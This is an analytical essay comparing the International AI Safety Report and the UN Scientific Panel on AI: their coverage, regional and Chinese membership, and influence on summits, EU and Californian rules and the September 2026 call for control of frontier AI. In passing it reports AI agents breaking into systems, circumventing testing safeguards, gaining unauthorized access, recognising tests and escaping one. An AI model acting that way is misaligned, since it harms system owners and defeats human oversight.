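UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same launch that AI could be "the most powerful engine for development". Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword to the Safety Report that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. The main argument for covering benefits is that a government also takes a risk when it decides not to use AI, and a list of AI's dangers would leave that risk out. For example, some aid agencies send cash or food when forecasts predict a crop failure, before families run out of money. The Panel reports evidence from 12 countries that such early help can improve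 diets and reduce skipped meals. However, this evidence is about the value of acting early and does not isolate what AI added.

Evidence of benefits also often comes from people with something to sell. The Panel reports that an AI health assistant correctly diagnosed 93% of cases in tests, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Its source is a trade-press article about a product from the health arm of Sber, a Russian bank, but the Panel doesn't name Sber. An assessment that covers benefits has to be as sceptical of such claims as of alarming ones.

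### How the two bodies chose

Bengio says the 2026 Safety Report was narrowed to "emerging risks" because careful work is valuable where uncertainty is high, and because he wanted the report to complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. His team planned the edition between February and July 2025, before the General Assembly created the Panel that August. Governments had already promised a panel, so the team could reasonably expect one, but it could not know how well the Panel would cover the subjects the Safety Report dropped.

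The Panel has covered some of them much better than others. Market concentration and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries each get a two-page section. Bias and privacy each get a few short items. The environment gets one main point and an entry in the list of evidence gaps. The Panel mentions copyright twice in passing but makes no finding on it, so a government that wants an international assessment of AI and copyright has to go back to the Safety Report of January 2025.

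The word "emerging" is also misleading, because some of these risks already cause documented harm. The Safety Report still covers scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, which criminals can produce with older, freely available models, but it does not cover bias in the newest models. The report's scope seems to depend partly on which subjects the team thought others would cover.

The table compares the space that the two reports give to five subjects. The Safety Report's page counts come from its contents page.

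| Subject | Safety Report, 2026 | *Preliminary Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 7 pages | A box across two pages, and part of a section on security |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages | One item in the list of evidence gaps, and passing mentions |
| Loss of control | 8 pages | One item in a section on agents, and short passages elsewhere |
| Jobs | 5 pages | Part of a section on the economy that is under two pages long |
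| Influence and manipulation | 7 pages | Much of two sections that together fill about five pages |

The main chapters of the Safety Report fill about 130 pages and those of the *Preliminary Report* fill 36, so a subject with the same share of each would get about two pages from the Panel for every seven in the Safety Report. The Panel gives cyber attacks and jobs about that much space. It gives influence and manipulation roughly twice their proportional share, and biological weapons and loss of control far less than theirs. Page counts are a crude measure of attention and don't measure quality, but these differences are too large for layout to explain.

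The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broad mandate but still had to choose what to cover. It writes that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it doesn't explain how it chose them. Publishing the criteria would let a government see whether a subject is missing because the evidence is weak, because another body covers it, or because the Panel lacked time.

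### What the military exclusion removes

The Panel left out military uses of AI because the General Assembly barred it from assessing them. Its list of evidence gaps therefore mentions chemical and biological misuse only by "non-State actors". The mandate covers a terrorist group that uses AI to make a pathogen, but not a government's weapons programme.

The distinction is hard to apply to a group that a government secretly equips, or to a model that would help both. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. States and the groups they sponsor are the most likely to have such resources, so the Panel may have to ignore part of what that judgement implies.

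The Panel has not said whether the exclusion covers hacking by states. Its passages on cyber attacks mention criminals, "bad actors" and private actors, but never governments. It does cite Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign run largely by AI, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But the citation is in a box on open-source models, and the Panel does not describe the campaign or say who was behind it. The Safety Report, which the resolution does not bind, refers to groups associated with states.

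Part of this loss matters little in practice, because governments classify most information about their weapons programmes and the Panel could not have read it. But researchers have published plenty on autonomous weapons and on AI that helps armies choose targets. The Safety Report has no section on military AI either. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but those talks are about possible rules and don't produce a regular scientific assessment.

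### Overlap and coordination

Both bodies say they complement other work, and Bengio's team names the UN Panel. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel calls its position "distinct and complementary" but doesn't name the Safety Report. It contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" and says the Panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses. That claim is fair for the Panel's work on benefits and languages but wrong for frontier risks, on which the Safety Report's team had published an interim report and two full editions before the Panel first met.

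The Safety Report and the Panel are described in somewhat competing terms. Bengio's foreword calls the Safety Report "the most rigorous assessment" available, while UN officials call the Panel the first global scientific body on AI. Neither the Safety Report's statement of its scope nor the Panel's *FAQ* or first report mentions a formal agreement on who covers what, though one may exist.

The coordination that exists seems to depend largely on Bengio. The Panel's members elected him co-chair on 3 March 2026, a month after he published the Safety Report as its Chair. Two of the Safety Report's 24 senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also on the Panel, but none of the report's other senior advisers or named writers are.

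The Panel's report has 386 references and, by a count of its text, cites the Safety Report series eight times. These citations are few, but they support some of the Panel's central points about safety. The Key Update of October 2025 is the only source it cites on biological misuse. The Panel lists the 2026 Safety Report twice under different numbers, so a reader could mistake one source for two. Bengio also belongs to the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and the Panel cites the Board's brief on AI deception.

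Bengio's double role lets him see what each team is planning, steer one away from repeating the other's work, and bring the Safety Report's expertise to a Panel that had very little time. But if the Panel found a serious error in the Safety Report, one of the Panel's co-chairs would be responsible for it. He has the final say on the Safety Report but less power on the Panel, where Ressa is also co-chair and the 38 other members can disagree with him.

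Bengio's presence on both bodies hasn't prevented confusion either, since they still define loss of control differently. The simplest remedy would be for someone else to chair the next Safety Report. If he keeps both posts, other Panel members should lead the work on any finding that rests mainly on the Safety Report.

### One body or two

The best case for a merger is that each body has what the other lacks. The Panel has a much wider mandate because the General Assembly appointed it, but Ressa said that its members wrote their first report in about a month and a half. The Safety Report has an experienced writing team and an established system of outside review, but only a minority of governments nominated advisers. A merger would also save reviewers from reading two drafts on the same subjects and give governments one definition of loss of control instead of two.

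A merger under the UN would probably extend the military exclusion to the Safety Report's work, including its findings on state-linked hackers. It would also remove a check on mistakes. For instance, an official who had read the Safety Report's more cautious account of employment would have had reason to question the Panel's claim that institutions explain the difference between Danish and American job figures.

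This check is less valuable the more one body borrows from the other. Suppose each has a 10% chance of misjudging a question. If they work independently, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the second adopts the first's answer on three questions in ten, both will be wrong 3.7% of the time. Even fully independent teams could still be misled by errors in the studies they share. A critic in Tech Policy Press points out that the Panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The Safety Report also uses a lot of company evidence, so a misleading test result could easily get into both.

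The other argument for two bodies is that one could continue if the other lost political support. They depend on different governments and donors, so the British government could withdraw its staff from the Safety Report without closing the Panel. But the Panel would be a poor replacement at present, because it only mentions biological and chemical weapons in a list of gaps, while the Safety Report covers them in seven pages. Both bodies also depend on Bengio, and both have lost the support of the United States.

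Neither argument fits well with the promise to be complementary. If the bodies divided the subjects cleanly between them, they would avoid duplication, but neither could check the other or take over its work. The division is already blurring. The Panel's first brief was about loss of control, a central subject of the Safety Report, while the brief it had planned on the environment has not yet appeared.

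The two bodies should both cover a few subjects where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and jobs. Each team could write its main conclusions on these subjects before reading the other's draft, then publish any differences that remain. They could divide the other subjects, including copyright and the environment, and use the same definitions. This would cost more than a merger, but much less than two complete reports.

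After a few rounds, governments could judge whether the overlap was worth paying for. If the teams kept reaching the same conclusions from the same studies, there would be a good case for merging them. If they often differed, and later evidence showed that one had been wrong, the second assessment would have been worth funding. In 2027, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the Panel, and they could use that review to ask both bodies for a public plan.

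## Who takes part: the Global South and China

An assessment can't cover everything, so its members must judge what matters, and where they live and work influences that judgment a good deal. A wider membership might change which questions a panel asks and which studies it uses, or it might leave the text unchanged and only make more governments willing to accept it. When the UN Panel was appointed, Guterres promised, in remarks published by the United Nations, that it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. That promise means little for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, unless the content changes too.

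### Members and writers by region

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups. The Western group includes western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The table counts the Panel's members from their published UN biographies and the Safety Report's contributors from the list in its 2026 edition.

| UN regional group | States in the group | UN Panel members, by nationality | UN Panel members, by main workplace | Countries that nominated Safety Report advisers | Safety Report writers, by workplace |
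|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 15 | 23 | 13 | 30 |

Two of the Safety Report's 33 writers are independent, so the last column adds up to 31. A few of the Panel's members were hard to assign to one country. The table lists Maria Ressa under the Philippines, although she also teaches at Columbia University, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso under Luxembourg, where he is a professor.

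Allocating the Panel's seats in proportion to the number of states in each group would give the Western group six and Africa 11. Allocating them by number of AI researchers would favour the West far more, so the actual split is a compromise. About half the members are nationals of developing countries. However, according to the country list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, 156 of the 193 UN member states have no national on the Panel, including Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country.

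Counting members by workplace instead of nationality gives a quite different distribution. Four of the eight Africans hold university posts in Europe or North America: Bissyandé, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt (in Zürich), Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal (at Princeton) and Rita Orji of Nigeria (in Canada). Iran's member teaches at Carnegie Mellon. Eight members have posts at American universities, but only two of them sit on the Panel as Americans.

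Bissyandé sees his ties to both Europe and West Africa as an advantage. In a statement published by AI4D, a network for research on AI and development, he said that he was anchored in both a European research institution and "the concrete realities of AI development in West Africa", where he helped found an AI centre. He has a point, because a post in Luxembourg probably brings better computing and more time for research. But the count by nationality overstates how many members deal every day with slow connections, small budgets and software that doesn't support the local language.

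The Safety Report's writers are much less varied, at least by employer. None works at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though some may well come from those regions, since Bengio and colleagues do not give nationalities. The only writer at an Asian institution, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI in Beijing. People from the Global South mostly join later, as advisers or reviewers. The reviewers of the 2026 edition included the African Centre for Technology Studies and two African technology companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala. Reviewers can correct a draft, but they will find it harder to add a subject that the writers did not plan to cover.

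### What balance rules achieved at the IPCC

The IPCC has tried for decades to balance its membership. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the world's regions share the seats on the Bureau. These rules, and pressure from governments, have affected who writes its reports. By the IPCC's figures, people from developing countries and economies in transition made up 37% of the experts chosen for the Fifth Assessment, 44% for the Sixth and about half for the Seventh.

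*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that about 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an IPCC author.

A seat on an assessment doesn't guarantee influence over the text, however. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced where the people who wrote the Fifth Assessment's volume on mitigation had studied and with whom they published. A large share of them, wherever they came from, had trained at American and British institutions, and a small number regularly wrote papers together. Corbera and colleagues concluded that wider geographic participation may bring less variety of opinion than people expect.

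The Panel's biographies also suggest that its 37 nationalities do not provide 37 independent ways of looking at AI, because some members from other countries trained in the United States or Britain. Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico took his doctorate at Tulane University in New Orleans, Juho Kim of South Korea at MIT, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde at University College London. Their training doesn't make their views American or British.

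For *Climate for women in climate science* (2018), Gay-Antaki and Liverman surveyed more than a hundred women who had been IPCC authors. Many described the experience as positive, but some said that their nationality, race or command of English had made it harder to be heard. The two co-chairs of a working group have equal rank, but the co-chair from the richer country has easier access to the support staff, because that country's government has usually pafor and hosted them.

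The largest obstacle is the shortage of research. *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* (Overland et al., 2022) estimates that only 3.8% of global climate research funding between 1990 and 2019 went to work on Africa, and that institutions in Europe and North America received most of that money. An African author who joins the IPCC therefore has few studies on Africa to assess.

The UN Panel has copied the co-chair rule but could easily repeat the rest of this history. Unpaid work with dozens of online meetings is easier for a professor with research assistants than for one with a full teaching load. Paying for assistants for members who lack them would probably improve balance more than adding a few seats.

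### What changed in the text

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's wider membership shows most clearly in the *Preliminary Report*'s treatment of languages. The Panel reports that machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and that a Tigrinya-speaking patient might read about "intravenous insecticides". It concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language until somebody has adapted and tested them for it. A world map shows how many AI models and datasets exist for each country's native languages, and the Panel cites recent studies finding that the gap between dominant and neglected languages isn't narrowing.

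The references suggest that members from several regions, not only Africa, contributed to the Panel's coverage of languages. Anna Korhonen, a Finn who works at Cambridge, co-wrote the paper behind the Panel's figures on how many languages AI leaves out. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates led another paper, which presented tests for African languages. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, who co-founded the African language research group Masakhane, has also spent years on the problem. These members share a research subject, so an appointments committee that wanted languages covered should have looked at candidates' publications as well as their nationalities.

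In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put AI adoption at over 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Panel argues that access, the focus of much of the debate, is only part of the divide, because a country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data can gain access while losing control over standards, safeguards and how well the system suits local needs. It also notes the "coercive power" of a supplier that can withdraw computing support. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

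This changes the assessment of open-weight models. The Safety Report discusses them in its section on managing risk. The Panel accepts the safety problems described there, but adds that a ministry can run such a model without sending sensitive data abroad, and that nobody can switch it off from another country. A government in Nairobi choosing software for its hospitals needs to know about both the safety problems and these advantages.

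These differences may be due to the scope of each assessment as well as its membership. The General Assembly asked for an assessment of opportunities as well as risks, so any group of authors would have had to cover development to some extent. The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report also had a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, before the team narrowed the report's scope. The Panel could help separate the two explanations by recording which members proposed each main finding.

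Wider membership has done much less to broaden the evidence, which the Panel acknowledges still comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The Panel warns that economic policy based on this evidence may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The few studies from other settings are useful. International Labour Organization and World Bank research on Latin America found that the workers most exposed to generative AI were mainly urban, educated and in formal jobs, so forecasts of disruption based on American offices could mislead a country where most people work informally. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and later studies in Kenya found that a similar tool in English improved outcomes.

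A broader panel can also let in weak evidence. In its box on open-source models, the Panel cites Russian-language posts by the developers of GigaChat and YandexGPT about their own products. It also lists the AI Journey conference alongside the Bletchley and New Delhi summits as a place where governments and developers talk. The conference is run by the Russian bank Sber, which employs the Panel's Russian member. These are small matters, and the Panel treats American companies' posts similarly elsewhere in the report, but a panel that welcomes sources from more countries needs to apply the same test to all of them.

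### China's part in both bodies

Both of China's members of the UN Panel work close to government. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government helped set up. Haitao Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute and works to connect research with policy and industry. China's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, also helped convene the private dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The 18 companies that reviewed the report's 2026 edition include Naver and LG of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

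China voted for the Panel's members in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, while the United States voted against. The United Nations summary of the meeting reports that the Chinese delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In 2024 the General Assembly had already adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The *Preliminary Report* has a section on capacity, but the subject is not on the Panel's list of planned briefs.

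China's official response to the report was restrained. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, mostly repeats the UN's press release. It quotes Bengio, Ressa and Guterres but no Chinese official.

*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from China's Fudan University, calls the Panel's report a positive and pragmatic start and argues that the two Chinese members made it more comprehensive from a Global South perspective. It welcomes the Panel's recognition of Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It also notes that rich countries and a foundation paid for the work, and says that such support should bring shared ownership as well as an agenda. It wants the Panel's next subjects to include export controls on chips, which the United States has used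 to limit China's access to advanced hardware. The article summarises the Panel's findings at length but leaves out those on government surveillance and state control of the media.

China is also building its own venue. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. The plan emphasises helping developing countries and coordinating rules, so it overlaps more with the Global Dialogue than with the Panel. The organization could still affect the Panel indirectly, because governments that received models, training and computing through it would have less need for the Panel's assessments.

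### Whether China's presence is worth the constraint

People who consider China indispensable point first to its share of the technology. Chinese institutions produced more than twice as many notable models in 2025 as all other countries except the United States combined. A report on frontier AI written only by Americans and Europeans would describe Chinese systems from the outside, and the Chinese government could dismiss any unwelcome finding as a rival's opinion.

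So far the evidence supports the second half of that argument better than the first. China voted for the Panel, and its state media and one of its leading universities treated the result respectfully. But the Panel's account of Qwen and DeepSeek relies on technical reports that the developers had already published, and nothing in it suggests that the Chinese members contributed information that outsiders lacked.

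Others argue that a panel with Chinese members will leave out what Beijing doesn't want to read. Both of China's members run institutions that depend on official goodwill, and their promise not to take instructions can't protect them at home. The *Preliminary Report* gives some grounds for suspicion. It warns that AI allows governments to monitor whole populations, and that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, but it names no government in either passage. It also doesn't mention the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic blamed for an espionage campaign.

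The Panel is just as reticent about other countries. It describes fake telephone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without saying that he was President Biden. In its account of Romania's annulled presidential election, it doesn't name TikTok, the platform involved, or mention that Romanian officials suspected Russia. UN bodies often avoid naming states, and the Panel might have written these passages much the same way without any Chinese members. It does name China and the United States when it describes how few countries control the technology. It also warns that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture", a warning that a Chinese official would probably not have chosen to include.

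The 2026 edition of the Safety Report mentions state hackers even though China had a nominee and two senior advisers, so Chinese participation need not prevent a report from doing so. But those people could only advise, whereas members of the UN Panel have to reach a broad consensus, which gives each of them more influence over the wording. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the British delegate urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The Panel's first report doesn't include them.

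Researchers could test the suspicion that Chinese members constrain the Panel's text, even without access to its meetings. They could collect incidents from the Panel's sources in which somebody had identified a responsible government, and count how often the Panel also named that government. If it omitted China much more often than the United States or countries with no member on the Panel, that would be good evidence of a constraint. If it omitted nearly all governments, the cause would more likely be the UN's usual practice, and removing the Chinese members would make the Panel much less accepted without making its text franker.

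## What influence the assessments have had on policy

To show that an assessment influenced policy, there must be some reason to think the outcome would have been different without it. A government's approval is not enough, because ministers welcome reports at summits when doing so commits them to nothing, and officials who have already chosen a policy can usually find a sentence that supports it. The public record does not yet contain good evidence that the UN Panel has changed a policy. The best case for the Safety Report is a Californian law, which it influenced indirectly.

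### A ladder of influence

| Degree of influence | What would show it | Why the outcome would have differed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official text names the assessment | A citation alone gives no reason |
| Shaped an agenda | Governments take up a subject after publication | They had ignored it before, and no event or lobbying explains the change |
| Changed wording | An official text repeats a definition or figure peculiar to the assessment | Earlier drafts lacked it, and no older source contains it |
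| Changed a decision | A government adopts, drops or alters a rule or a budget | Officials had written down a different plan beforehand |

Shared vocabulary is usually weak evidence that an assessment influenced policy. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that the Safety Report changed a declaration, then finds "loss of control" in the declaration. The phrase is common, so it might be only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the report had an effect as if it had none, which would raise the chance to 23%. Stronger evidence would be a definition that otherwise appears only in the report and was missing from an earlier draft of the declaration, written before the report came out. That might be ten times as likely if the report had an effect, which would raise the chance from 20% to 71%.

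### Three summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union stated that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. The Safety Report covers both subjects, but its interim edition came out only four days before the summit opened, and officials negotiate such statements for weeks. Government nominees had seen drafts of the report, so it may have had some influence. However, the interim edition had found no strong evidence that current systems helped with weapons, so it was an unlikely source for the ministers' concern.

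The Paris summit of February 2025 was a better opportunity for the Safety Report to influence policy, because its first full edition had come out almost two weeks earlier. Yet the leaders included none of the report's findings on weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control in their statement. They commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and wrote mostly about access, sustainability and jobs. Britain, which supplies much of the report's staff, refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement neglected national security.

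Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* predicted that the second full edition of the report would help frame the debate there. That month, the United States signed the summit's declaration but declined to back the new edition. Signing a summit declaration therefore doesn't show that a government accepts the evidence presented there.

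### A European code and a Californian law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters knew the Safety Report, since Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the report's early editions, was a vice-chair.

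But the AI Act had already pointed to most of these risks. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim edition came out. One of its recitals borrows the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" from the diplomatic declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park, when they commissioned the Safety Report. The code would probably have listed much the same risks without the report. A researcher could look for smaller effects by comparing the code's drafts of December 2024 and March 2025, since the first full edition came out between them.

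In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Newsom signed it that September. The law's opening findings credit the expert group and repeat its call for a "robust and transparent evidence environment".

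This is good evidence that the experts changed the wording, and they probably helped to change the decision too. Wiener had already wanted similar duties in 2024, but the report gave the governor, who had vetoed an earlier bill, a reason to sign this one. The new bill was also milder, which would have made it easier to sign even without the report. The California experts used the Safety Report's three categories of risk to help organise their argument, but none of the law's duties depends on those categories.

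### Australia's change of course

Australia had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. In September 2024, its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would also have applied to the most capable general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, though it also promised an AI safety institute. Australia thus moved away from binding rules while the Safety Report's findings on biological weapons and cyber attacks became more worrying.

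Nine months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed an international call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The second full edition of the Safety Report had come out in the meantime, but so had news of the agent break-ins.

### What Geneva did with the Preliminary Report

At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, António Guterres said that the Global Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to a United Nations transcript. The two-day meeting in Geneva included a presentation of the report. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

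The Dialogue's main written result was a summary that its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET). One is that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.

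Governments had made both points before the Panel did. Consultations began in January, and organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a press release carried by EIN Presswire, states that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' list of AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" also closely matches a theme that ranked high in the submissions. The Panel did not put capacity on the agenda, though it may have strengthened the argument that access is not enough.

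People involved in the process had set higher standards for success. Finlay runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and helped lead the Geneva session on safety. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay hoped for a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, including closer links between the Panel and the national institutes that test models. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposed six results, starting with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, but allowed two Dialogues to achieve them.

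It is too early to say that the Dialogue has failed the second test. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a later article from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, quotes the co-chairs as finding that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task. They must run the second Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027 and get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Governments will have the Panel's findings when they negotiate that text, so it should be a much better test of influence than a chair's summary.

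### The September call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep AI under human control (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first signatories were 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

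The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

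Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is not binding and defines no thresholds.

The call names neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report. The Panel published its brief on loss of control the same day, so most signatories had probably agreed on the call's text before they could read the brief. They cited as evidence AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which describes the summer's break-ins. They also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives", who include Bengio, so he may have had some influence as an individual. Guterres welcomed both the call and the brief, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق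 دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but the signatories did not connect the two.

Ten of the 20 signatories had nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. Of the 29 countries with a nominee, 34% signed, compared with 6% of the 164 without one. Taking part in the report might have made governments more willing to sign, but the countries that nominate advisers are also the ones already active on AI. Finland and Norway, which started the initiative, had no nominee.

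Two days later, Bengio briefed the UN Security Council as the Panel's co-chair. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. In November, nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) supports aligning how the signatories classify incidents and sharing information about serious ones.

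The match with Bengio's request may not reflect influence, because Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar request at the same meeting and the September call had already asked for shared incident reports. The declaration lists the efforts it builds on, including the September call, the Security Council meeting and the commitments companies made in Seoul, but it does not list either assessment.

Bengio's speech also makes the Panel's influence harder to measure. In July he had told reporters that making policy recommendations would "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide scientific evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). If governments adopt a measure he proposed in September, they may be responding to his advocacy rather than to the assessment.

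### Whether the break-ins explain more than the reports

Governments already had the *Preliminary Report* when they met in Geneva, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems. The areas of agreement there concerned benefits, divides and capacity. By September, after news of the break-in had spread, 20 countries wanted the UN to explore creating a body that could verify what AI systems can do. The report was available on both occasions, but the break-in was public only on the second, which suggests that the break-in made more difference. The comparison is imperfect because the co-chairs in Geneva had to keep the support of 163 delegations, while Stubb and Støre needed only countries willing to join them for the September proposal.

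Warnings from company leaders are another possible explanation for the appeal. Støre said he had acted because representatives of AI companies had expressed concerns. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the appeal followed a series of public warnings, including calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow development. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of AI firms as pleading with the UN to control the technology they were building.

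The American government rejects international oversight but has acted on some of the dangers the assessments describe. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said planned talks with China would look for ways to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Both assessments discuss that danger, but so do American agencies and companies, which are more likely to have influenced a government that voted against the Panel.

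Defenders of the assessments can reply that an alarming event only helps if officials already understand it. A minister who had read about models that recognise when they are being tested would have more easily understood why a model's escape from a test mattered. This kind of influence is plausible, and it would leave few traces in official documents. Researchers could check for it by asking the officials who drafted the September call what they had read, and when.

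Critics of the call, such as Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubt that its main proposal would help soon enough. He said that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants authorities to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, backed by the threat of prison sentences or fines in the billions. If he is right, governments lack the will to use powers they already have, and another assessment would do little to change that.

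### How long ozone and climate assessments took

| Assessment | Decision | Interval | What carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others, 1986 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Under two years | Talks that followed the Vienna Convention of 1985 |
| Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | Agreement in London to end production of CFCs, June 1990 | 27 months | The protocol's reviews |
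| First IPCC report, August 1990 | UN climate convention, May 1992 | 21 months | A UN negotiating committee |
| IPCC report on 1.5 degrees, October 2018 | British net-zero law, June 2019 | Under nine months | The Climate Change Act of 2008 |

Two of these cases have better evidence of influence than the interval alone, which does not prove it. On 4 March 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, wrote to American senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had convened, reported on 15 March that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. Its work on substitutes made the decision easier, but its letter had taken the opposite position less than three weeks before.

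Britain's net-zero target can also be traced clearly to the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming. A week after the report was published, ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the national emissions target in light of it. The advisers recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament wrote that target into law. The Climate Change Act had already set up the advisory body, the original target and a quick way to amend it, so ministers did not need new institutions or procedures.

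Changing decisions isn't the same as solving the problem, however. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still about 60% higher than in 1990.

By this standard, the AI assessments are not late. The Safety Report's interim edition is two and a half years old, and the UN Panel published its first report only in July 2026. But they lack a set of rules that governments have to revisit when the evidence changes. The European code of practice may come closest, because the EU can revise it without passing a new law.

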